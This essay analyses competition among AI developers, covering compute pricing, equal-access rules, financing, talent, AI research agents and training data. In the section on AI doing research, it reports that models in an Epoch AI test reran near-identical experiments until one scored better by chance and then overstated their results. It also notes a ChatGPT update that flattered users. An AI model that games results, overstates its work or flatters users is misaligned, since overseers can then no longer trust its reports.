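How much equal pricing helps a smaller developer depends on the price. If a provider charged everyone what the smaller developer used to pay, the smaller developer would gain nothing and the larger one would lose 40% of its compute. If the provider had a fixed number of chips and only these two customers, it could rent out all of them at a single price 39% below the smaller developer's old price and less than 2% above the larger one's. The smaller developer would then get 64% more compute. If the provider had many small customers, the single price would be higher, so each of them would gain less.

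Any gain would also be temporary unless the smaller developer's budget grew as fast as the leaders'. A 67% increase in compute equals about five or six months of growth in OpenAI's compute spending, which has been tripling each year. If the smaller developer's budget stayed flat for that long, the gap would return to its original size.

### What it costs to compete

The budgets in the example are close to real ones. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $100 million and $250 million over later twelve-month periods. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took the Chinese figures from documents the two companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They also estimated what share of spending went into final training runs, which produce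 the models a company releases. The last column below multiplies spending by that share.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Cost of those runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

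News stories about cheap AI models often quote the cost of a single training run, which leaves out the experiments, generated data and unreleased models that take up most of a developer's research compute. Z.ai's final runs cost $27 million, but a competitor that raised that much would have only about an eighth of the compute budget Z.ai needed. It would also have to hire staff, pay for inference and start work on the next model before the current one became outdated.

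A follower may skip some of the experiments, because it can see what worked for the leaders. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, its video model, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%. The data offer little support for the idea that followers need far less experimentation, though the experiments they need might still be smaller than a leader's.

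The leaders' budgets have since grown much larger. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in testimony, about triple the year before (Epoch AI). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These totals include inference, so they aren't directly comparable with the research budgets above.

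According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 (Epoch AI), so research was about 60% of its compute spending. If OpenAI's share were the same in 2026, its research compute would cost roughly $30 billion, 150 times the smaller developer's $200 million. The second-tier developers' budgets have probably grown too, but they would have needed to grow sixfold in two years to keep the gap at 25 times.

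### Why cheaper compute may not bring in more firms

The calculation so far takes each budget as given, but developers decide how much to spend partly by looking at their rivals. The economist John Sutton studied this kind of competition in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) to find out why some industries stay concentrated no matter how large their markets become.

A sunk cost is money a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. In some industries, technology largely sets this cost, like the cost of building a plant of the smallest efficient size. In others, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and whoever spends more has a better or better-known product. Sutton called the second kind endogenous, meaning competition determines its size.

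His argument is easiest to follow with equal-sized firms:

1. Suppose customers spend a total of *S* each year and *N* firms share the market equally. Each sells *S*/*N*. More competitors also mean lower margins, and in Sutton's standard example each firm keeps a fraction 1/*N* of its sales. Its profit before paying the sunk cost is then *S*/*N*².
2. If entry costs a fixed amount *F*, firms keep entering until *S*/*N*² = *F*, so *N* = √(*S*/*F*). A larger market or a cheaper entry cost brings in more firms.
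3. If firms can instead buy higher quality by raising *F*, a larger market makes quality more valuable, because a better product wins more sales. Every firm spends more.
4. The extra spending uses up the profit that would have attracted another firm, so the market grows and the number of firms stays the same.

In the simplest version of the model, the cost of quality *u* is proportional to *u* raised to a power β, which measures how steeply costs rise as quality improves. The number of firms, *N*, satisfies *N* + 1/*N* − 2 = β/2, so it depends only on β and not on the size of the market or the price of inputs. If β is 8/3, for example, the market supports exactly three firms.

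| Situation | If the entry cost is fixed | If firms compete on quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market of 90 | 3 firms spending 10 each | 3 firms spending 10 each |
| Market grows to 360 | 6 firms spending 10 each | 3 firms spending **40** each |
| Market of 90, compute at a quarter of the price | 6 firms spending 2.5 each | 3 firms spending 10 each on **four times the compute** |

The last row is the relevant one for an equal-access rule. When the entry cost is fixed, cheaper compute doubles the number of firms. But when firms compete on quality, each spends the same amount as before and gets more compute, so a newcomer has to match a higher standard.

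The rule would mainly help the firms that now pay more for compute, rather than make it cheaper for everyone. Sutton's simple model doesn't include differences in what firms pay. A developer that pays 67% more than its rivals may be unable to compete, and equal terms could let it in. But if the market supports only three firms at the frontier, the newcomer might replace one of them rather than become a fourth. Users could benefit if the newcomer were better, but power would be no more dispersed.

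The recent history of AI fits the theory fairly well. Chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year (Epoch AI), and Anthropic responded by buying far more compute rather than saving money. Its compute spending rose about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. There are still only about three frontier developers by capability. But three years of one industry can't prove the theory, and investors' enthusiasm for AI could have produced the same pattern.

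Sutton's theory doesn't fit the industry completely. Inference isn't a sunk cost, because a developer needs more of it only as it gains customers, so a good part of that 90-fold increase falls outside the theory. Followers can learn from a leader's models at much lower cost, which makes heavy spending on quality less rewarding. Some customers are also content with a cheaper model that is several months behind. The theory allows for this, because it sets a lower limit on concentration only where enough customers will switch to a better product, and an industry that serves many different needs can support many firms.

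AI developers may also not have reached the stable outcome the theory describes. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai had expenses of $312 million and revenue of $27 million (Epoch AI), so investors were paying for most of its work. The market may eventually support fewer developers than investors do now.

On balance, the theory fits the frontier better than the rest of the industry. Developers at the frontier compete mainly on quality, and they have used each improvement in chips to build better models. An equal-access rule could therefore help more developers survive behind the frontier without adding any to it.

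### Would guaranteed supply attract investors?

Supporters of the rule can reasonably reply that a legal guarantee of supply might help a developer raise more money, because investors may hesitate to fund a company that could be refused chips. More funding would reduce the budget gap, which matters much more than the price gap. If a developer's budget doubled from $200 million to $400 million, the remaining gap would fall from 25-fold to 12.5-fold, a bigger improvement than ending the 40% discount would bring.

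It's hard to say how much more money a new lab would raise if its chip supply were guaranteed. New AI labs raised money in early 2026, when chips were scarcest, and SemiAnalysis lists their fundraising among the causes of the shortage. So the lack of guaranteed supply didn't deter every investor. It may have deterred some or led others to invest less, but nobody has measured this.

Lenders worry instead about who will pay the rent for the next five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on infrastructure, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion in debt. About $34.5 billion is for Google-designed chips, which a separate company will buy and lease to Anthropic for five years. The other $15.2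 billion is for data centres that Anthropic will use through the cloud company Fluidstack.

Anthropic's suppliers made most of this possible. Broadcom, which helps produce the chips, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of that debt, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year, though some of it arises because the lenders charging 5.75% also get their money back first. Google gave similar support for the data centres in case Fluidstack missed its rent.

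Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier. Nishball and colleagues call financing one of the biggest obstacles to making compute widely available, and The Information, summarising a panel of executives from three AI cloud companies, calls capital the main bottleneck. These views are compatible because some developers can borrow more easily than others. Anthropic could borrow because it had fast-growing revenue and two large suppliers willing to guarantee its payments. A new developer would have neither, even with a legal right to buy compute.

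The same problem gives cloud providers a financial reason to prefer large customers. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by its contract with Meta, while its ordinary bonds yielded about 10%. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a rise in borrowing costs of about that size would cut a provider's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. If the rule required CoreWeave to offer a start-up the same terms as Meta, somebody would have to bear the extra risk. CoreWeave might charge everyone more or build fewer data centres. If the rule let it charge for credit risk, the start-up would still pay more than Meta.

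Nishball and colleagues describe a programme in which Nvidia takes on the risk itself. It guarantees a neocloud a minimum income for about six years, so lenders don't need a hyperscaler's contract. The neocloud can then rent to start-ups for shorter periods. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any rent above the guaranteed level. In one illustration, a start-up pays $6.75 an hour, the guaranteed minimum is $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23. The start-up gets chips it might otherwise have been refused, but pays well above the long-term price. A government that wanted to help new developers could offer similar guarantees, but it would risk paying for empty data centres if demand collapsed.

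### Banning credits and cloud-provider investment

Parts of Ramzanali's sample bill could make it harder for new developers to raise money. For example, the bill would ban cloud credits, which a young company with little cash may depend on, because providers use them to attract start-ups that later find it difficult to leave.

Whether a developer gained would depend on how much of its compute the credits had paid for. Suppose a developer has $120 million in cash and $80 million in credits, which together buy $200 million of compute at the small customer's price. If the rule abolished the credits but gave the developer the 40% discount that large customers had, its cash alone would buy the same amount of compute ($120 million ÷ 0.6 = $200 million at the old price). With a discount of only 25%, its cash would buy $160 million worth at the old price, a fifth less than before.

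In general, a developer breaks even when the share of its compute budget covered by credits equals the discount it gains. The rule would help a mature second-tier developer that pays mostly in cash, but it would hurt a new company that runs mainly on credits, which is the kind of company the rule's supporters most want to help.

Investment by cloud providers involves much larger sums. Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic is nearly twice what Anthropic spent on research compute in all of 2025. The equal-access rule would still let Amazon invest, but Amazon would have less reason to do so if it couldn't offer better terms in return. The bill's separate ban on cloud providers owning AI developers would restrict investment more, particularly if lawmakers applied it to minority stakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have already used such investment to reach the frontier and can now pay for much of their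 compute from revenue, so a ban would most hurt the next developer that tried to follow them.

Guarantees raise a similar problem. If Google had to offer every comparable developer the support it gave Anthropic's data centres, it could comply by supporting none of them. The rule wouldn't apply to Broadcom, which doesn't rent out compute, so Broadcom could carry on as before.

Some of these losses may be worth accepting. Cloud providers have put most of their money into a few favoured developers, and a company that depends on Amazon for both chips and capital isn't much of a check on Amazon's power. Independent investors might also replace part of the money if they no longer had to compete with providers offering cheap compute as well as cash. But lawmakers could end favouritism without banning credits, by allowing a provider to offer them only if it published the terms and gave the same amount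 to every start-up of a similar size. This would preserve a source of funding for new developers that have few others.

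## Are talent and know-how scarcer than compute?

Some developers are short of talent and know-how, and others are short of compute. Meta and SpaceX have lacked leading models despite having plenty of chips, while Anthropic has had leading models but too few chips. Second-tier developers often lack both people and chips, and an equal-access rule would help them only with the chips.

### What a frontier team knows

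According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and fit the ideas that work into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. Epoch AI tried to list every task in frontier AI research and came up with more than sixty.

Published papers usually present the method that succeeded and leave out the exact mix of training data, the tricks that keep a run going on tens of thousands of chips, and the ideas that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones. Some know-how is also hard to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and every team that got one working had been in contact with people who had already built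 one.

Know-how is also partly a product of past compute. OpenAI spent more than 90% of its 2024 research compute on things other than final training runs, and presumably much of what it learned was which ideas don't work. Suppose that one idea in ten works and that a proper test costs $5 million. A team starting from scratch would spend about $50 million to find a good idea. A new colleague who already knew which idea worked would save the team $45 million, which helps explain why companies pay so much for experienced researchers.

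This knowledge spreads most fully when people change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3. Most of the leading American labs are based in California, which does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave for a rival immediately. Trade-secret law still forbids taking documents or code.

Papers and rumours carry less detail but reach more people. Just knowing that something is possible spares a follower much doubt. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing its method. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its training method. Developers can also study a rival's released models, inspect the design of open-weight ones and train their own models on a rival's outputs.

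By mid-2026 the best Chinese developers were seven to ten months behind the leader, so most know-how evidently doesn't stay secret for years. But a developer with a lead of a few months stays at the frontier as long as it keeps learning new things at the same rate.

### Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic

Meta probably had enough compute for a frontier model well before it had the team to build one. Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. That summer Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and began hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. News reports put a few of the pay offers above $100 million. About a year later, Meta's best model was roughly six months behind the leader and ahead of every Chinese developer's.

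The size of those offers is evidence that talent was scarce. A company with that many chips would probably not pay $100 million for one person unless it expected that person to make the chips much more productive. Even so, people cost less than compute. If Meta had hired 50 researchers at $100 million each over four years, they would have cost $1.25 billion a year, while renting the lab's million H100-equivalents at $1.34 an hour would cost about $11.7 billion a year. A second-tier developer with $200 million a year for research compute would find the same salaries much harder to afford, since one such researcher would cost $25 million a year, an eighth of that sum.

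But the hiring campaign doesn't fully explain Meta's progress, because Meta gave the new lab more compute at the same time. By outside estimates, Meta was using only about half of its AI chips for frontier AI in mid-2025. It then shifted more of them to the lab. Meta could have done this earlier, so poor management may also have contributed to its weak start.

SpaceX went further and rented out a data centre that it had built to train its own models. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025. SpaceX's own models trailed those of several developers with less compute, so it would have had a strong reason to keep the chips if it had expected them to close the gap. A lack of experienced researchers might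 explain why it rented them out instead, especially since half of the twelve founders of xAI, as the developer was then called, had left by February.

A simpler explanation, though, is that Anthropic had too many users for its chips and SpaceX had too few. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that SpaceX's Grok models earned less than $1 billion a year, when Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. SpaceX was also expanding Colossus 2 with newer chips, so it could rent out the older site and still have more compute for training. The contract lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, which would suit a company that might want the chips back. SpaceX's decision suggests that it valued those chips at less than the rent, but we can't tell from it whether SpaceX lacked talent, customers or cash.

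Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and its models have since matched or beaten OpenAI's. In October 2026 the two companies shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The next month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

One explanation is that Anthropic has a better team. Another is that OpenAI has more users and spends more of its compute on serving them, which would make the gap in research compute smaller. But this can't account for the whole gap. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. If OpenAI had spent the same amount, it would have been only about a quarter of its total cloud bill of about $16 billion, and less than the $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024. Cheaper chips and Anthropic's early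 focus on programming may also have made up some of the difference.

For Anthropic, at least, a shortage of compute limited sales and made its service less reliable. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but usage and revenue grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in early 2026 (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic had to ration access, and its main services were available about 99.1% of the time, which amounts to almost 80 hours of downtime a year (Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*).

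These three cases stand out because results did not match compute. In the wider field they mostly do, since the top three developers by compute at the end of 2025 were also the top three by capability. Anthropic is also not an example of a developer with little compute winning on talent. The rival it overtook had one and a half times its compute, a much smaller gap than 25-fold.

### How well can compute replace researchers?

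Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, *σ* is 2. A value above one means compute and researchers are substitutes, so a company can make up fairly well for a shortage of one by using more of the other. A value below one means they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back the whole company.

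The usual formula combines compute *K* and researchers *L* into an amount of research effort *F*:

*F*ʳ = *γK*ʳ + (1 − *γ*)*L*ʳ, where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

The weight *γ* sets how much compute matters relative to researchers. When *σ* is one, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*). With equal weights and a *σ* of 0.5, *r* is −1. A company that starts with one unit of each input and then gets ten times the compute with the same staff has 1/*F* = 0.5/10 + 0.5/1 = 0.55, so *F* is about 1.8. The table gives the results for other values.

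| Elasticity *σ* | Research effort with 10 times the compute | Research effort with 100 times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

With an elasticity of zero, the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as in the earlier example of a binding constraint. At 0.5, even unlimited compute could at most double its research effort. At 2, adding compute could increase its research effort without limit.

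In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do, and compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute.

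Their two models produced opposite results. In the first, which treats all research compute alike, *σ* was 2.58, so compute and researchers were strong substitutes. The second measures compute by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, and its *σ* was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and large experiments were almost perfect complements.

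The models disagree because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, the largest models need 100 times as much compute, and wages double. Researchers are now 20 times as expensive relative to raw compute. But a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before, so researchers are a fifth as expensive relative to experiments. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute throughout this period. In the first model, which uses the price of raw compute, they were switching to the input that had become cheaper, as they would if compute could substitute for researchers. In the second, which uses the cost of experiments, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive because their researchers couldn't do without it.

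Which model is closer to the truth depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If they predict them well, a clever team can save a lot of compute by testing ideas on a small scale. But if no one can trust an idea until it works at full size, adding researchers will mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

I would not put much weight on either number.

 

Whitfill and Wu urge caution about their results. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research as on training. The wrong fraction would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but it has probably changed. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second model, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never varied. If the first model were right, adding the size of training runs to it would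 not have changed its estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The first model's estimate also fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated compute prices another way.

The study also treats all employees as equally skilled. A company with 50 people who have built a frontier model counts the same as one with 50 new graduates, even though Meta was paying for that difference in skill.

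Later theoretical work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, compute for experiments, and data as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiments and researchers are strong complements, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model.

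The effect of an equal-access rule may depend less on the exact elasticity than it seems. Ending a 40% discount for large customers would give a smaller developer at most about 67% more compute. That increase would raise the example company's research effort by 25% if *σ* is 0.5 and by 31% if it is 2. Only an elasticity close to zero would eliminate the gain.

### Do researchers follow compute?

Supporters of the rule could argue that smaller developers lack talent because they lack compute. Researchers want to run large experiments, so they join companies that have the chips. If smaller developers had better access to compute, they would find it easier to hire.

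Talent does follow compute to some extent. Zuckerberg promised recruits "industry-leading levels of compute" as well as money. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in early 2025, raised $2 billion within months, largely on the reputation of its team. But within about a year, one co-founder had left for Meta and two others had returned to OpenAI. All three moved to companies with far more compute, though pay and disagreements with colleagues could also explain why they left.

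But compute doesn't always attract or keep people. SpaceX had some of the largest clusters in the world and still lost many of its founding researchers. Anthropic's founders left a company that had much more compute than they could expect to get soon. They and Murati raised money because investors trusted their teams, and they used it to pay for chips. So talent helps a company get compute at least as much as compute helps it recruit.

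The rule would also do little to change what a smaller developer could offer a recruit. Suppose a researcher wants to run a $50 million experiment. That is a quarter of a smaller developer's $200 million research budget, but 1% of a larger company's $5 billion budget. A 40% discount would cut the smaller developer's cost to $30 million, or 15% of its budget. The researcher would still have a much better chance of running the experiment at the larger company.

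If the extra compute did attract researchers, the benefit would be larger than calculated earlier. A developer that got 67% more compute and also hired 67% more researchers, as good as its current ones, would increase its research effort by 67% rather than 25 to 31%. But it would have to pay those researchers, and the rule provides no money for salaries.

### When AI does the research

The distinction between talent and compute becomes less clear as AI systems take over research work, because a developer can then use chips in place of some staff. OpenAI already does this on a large scale. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is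 doubling roughly every month*, found that the total value of this use was roughly doubling each month.

Running time is a poor measure of useful work, though. People at OpenAI still chose the research priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference.

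*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method slowed training. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then overstated their results in their reports.

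Coming up with ideas was only part of the difficulty. The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still didn't fully match its result. Fable 5 didn't either, even when Epoch AI gave it the full text. As with Collins's lasers, a written description was not enough for the models, although a skilled human team might have managed with it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern from a different kind of test. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all of the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. For now, compute can supply a lot of programming and monitoring but not much of the judgement that frontier teams compete for. This could change soon. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those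 of a year earlier, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Suppose agents become good enough to replace researchers, at $600 a working day, or roughly $150,000 a year, each. One developer has 100 researchers and a $200 million compute budget, and another has 1,000 researchers and $5 billion.

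| Share of compute budget spent on agents | Smaller developer's researchers and agents | Larger developer's researchers and agents | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10-fold |
| 15% | 300 | 6,000 | 20-fold |
| 50% | 767 | 17,667 | 23-fold |

The smaller developer gets much more research labour than it could have hired, but falls further behind the larger one. As agents increasingly outnumber people, the gap in labour approaches the 25-fold gap in budgets. If the larger developer also had a 40% discount on compute, the gap would approach 42-fold. Equal terms would therefore matter more than they do now, because the price of compute would affect labour as well as experiments, but the difference in budgets would also matter more.

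Agents also need chips for their experiments. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. The company's chips already seem to be in short supply. In August, new security rules cut the chips allocated to experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week, and other experiments took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A company with spare chips would have had less reason to reassign them so quickly.

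A developer that rents chips on equal terms would still need a good model to run on them. Leading developers can use their newest models for research before selling them, and their terms of service restrict customers from using the models to build competing ones. Open-weight models avoid those restrictions. But in October 2026 the best one was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, the only field for which Mantell and Stewart give a figure.

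## Is data a barrier that compute cannot remove?

Money and compute can remove most of the data barrier. A newcomer with enough money can get nearly every kind of training data the leaders have and use compute to generate some of the rest. The most expensive kind of data is practice tasks, which come with a way to score the model's answers. Many developers behind the frontier have avoided part of that cost by training on a leader's outputs, but the leaders began blocking this practice in 2026.

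Data once looked like a bigger obstacle. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) listed it with compute and talent among the scarce inputs that push the industry towards monopoly. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) concluded that several barriers to entry had proved lower than competition authorities feared. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of their project, but the evidence on most kinds of data also supports this conclusion.

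| Kind of data | How a newcomer can get it | Where it holds developers back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public web text | Free archives and its own crawlers | Hardly anywhere |
| Licensed text and books | Licences, or buying and scanning copies | Below the frontier, through cost |
| Records of how people use a product | A popular product of its own | Mainly below the frontier, in specialised products |
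| Expert-written examples | Specialist contractors | Below the frontier, through cost |
| Practice tasks | Contractors, its own engineers, other AI models | At the frontier and below it |

### Web pages and books

A language model first learns by predicting text, most of it from the web. Anyone can download much of this text. In 2024 the AI company Hugging Face published FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so a second-tier developer can gather tens of trillions of tokens.

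New text is getting harder to collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a widely used training set. Within a year, site owners had closed about 5% of its text to AI crawlers, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. They used robots.txt, a file of instructions that a crawler can ignore. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Established developers still have the pages they collected earlier. A newcomer can get many of the same pages from free archives but may have to pay for recent news and forum posts.

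According to news reports, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and Amazon pays *The New York Times* $20–25 million a year. At those prices, all three licences would cost a developer about $130 million a year, which is under 3% of a $5 billion research compute budget but about two-thirds of a $200 million one. No developer needs all three, and some of the money pays for the right to show articles to users. But a licence costs about the same whatever the buyer's size, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget.

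Copyright law has so far been less of a barrier to newcomers than the largest settlement suggests. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, an exception to copyright, but he did not excuse the company for building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

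The settlement covered past piracy and did not give Anthropic a licence for future training. Alsup did not object to buying printed books and scanning them, which Anthropic also did. Buying 480,000 second-hand books at $20 each would cost about $10 million, excluding scanning, which is less than 1% of the settlement.

Other rulings leave more doubt. Another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled in Meta's favour the same week but suggested that training on copyrighted books would often be illegal, because large numbers of AI-written books could hurt authors' sales. ROSS Intelligence lost a case over copying Westlaw's legal summaries to build a competing search tool, although the tool was not generative AI. Large developers can absorb this risk more easily. At its October 2026 rate, Anthropic earned $1.5 billion in about a week. The same bill would use up more than seven years of a research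 compute budget of $200 million a year.

### Do more users make a better model?

Vipra and Korinek expected AI models to become more valuable as more people used them. In the usual version of this argument, users' questions, corrections and ratings improve the model, which then attracts more users. A newcomer can't buy this data, because it comes from having customers.

The strength of the loop depends on how much extra user data improves a model and how many more users a better model attracts. Suppose that 10% more user data makes a model 1% better, and that a 1% better model attracts 3% more users. A developer that gains 10% more users would then gain another 3% through the loop, then 0.9%, and so on, for a total of about 14% (10% ÷ (1 − 0.3)). That advantage is useful but not decisive. The loop would let the leader take over the market only if each round added at least as many users as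 the one before.

Nobody seems to have measured both numbers for chatbots, but there are measurements of parts of the loop:

- In 2022 OpenAI trained a small version of GPT-3 using tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from customers, together with contractors' example answers and ratings. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. So user prompts were valuable, but OpenAI didn't need many of them.
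- In 2025 the coding company Cursor retrained its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor was handling over 400 million requests a day, far more than a new product could expect.
- Also in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. It partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
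- In web search, where the same argument is older, Allcott and colleagues (2025) estimated that giving Microsoft's Bing access to Google's click data would have only a limited effect on market shares.

The biggest developers' results also suggest the loop is weak for general capability. OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic, but Anthropic has matched or beaten its models. Cursor's result suggests the loop is stronger where users show quickly and clearly whether an answer was good, as programmers do when they accept or reject code.

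User data can also keep customers from switching to a competitor, even when it doesn't improve the underlying model. An assistant that remembers two years of someone's work is more useful to that person than an equally capable one without that history. Meyers and Bourreau name a user's usage history as a possible chokepoint that might need regulation. Equal access to compute would not address this problem directly, but a right to take that history to a competitor would.

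### Experts and practice tasks

After learning from general text, a model trains on examples of good work, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a lawyer's contract review. Developers hire experts to write these, usually through specialist companies. One such company, Mercor, said in late 2025 that it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. At $85 an hour, 50,000 examples that took four hours each would cost $17 million in wages. A second-tier developer could afford this, but it would be a noticeable expense.

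The experts are also available to more than one buyer. When Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a leading data supplier, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI cut back or ended their work with Scale and moved that work to its competitors. There is little sign that the switch slowed them down.

Practice tasks are used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that succeeded. A programming task might contain broken software, tools to repair it and hidden tests. Somebody has to build all of this and make sure that the model can't pass the tests without doing the work. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these training environments over the following year. One billion dollars is five times the smaller developer's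 research compute budget.

### Where compute can replace data

Compute can stretch a limited supply of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as using fresh text. Further repetition helped less and less, and eventually not at all. Developers also use models to rewrite web pages more clearly or to produce new exercises from them.

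A model that trains on its own unfiltered text can get worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model in a series on the previous model's output and found that the models gradually lost the rarer features of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) largely avoided the problem by keeping the human text and adding generated text to it. So a newcomer still needs some human text, but plenty of it is free.

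Compute can make up for much more missing human data when a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on mathematics and programming problems without showing it any human-written solutions. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model in effect produced its own worked examples, and an automatic check selected the good ones.

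This method is limited because many tasks have no reliable automatic check. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a business strategy is wise. A second model can grade the work, but the model in training may learn to get high grades without doing the task well.

The other limit is that the model has to succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem once in 20 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 96% chance of containing at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%, and almost every batch uses compute without producing a success. A stronger starting model therefore gets more out of the same compute. Help from experts or from another developer's model can get a weaker model to its first successes.

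### Training on a leader's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A leading developer's model can write worked answers, create practice tasks and grade attempts at them, so distillation can replace much of the expensive data.

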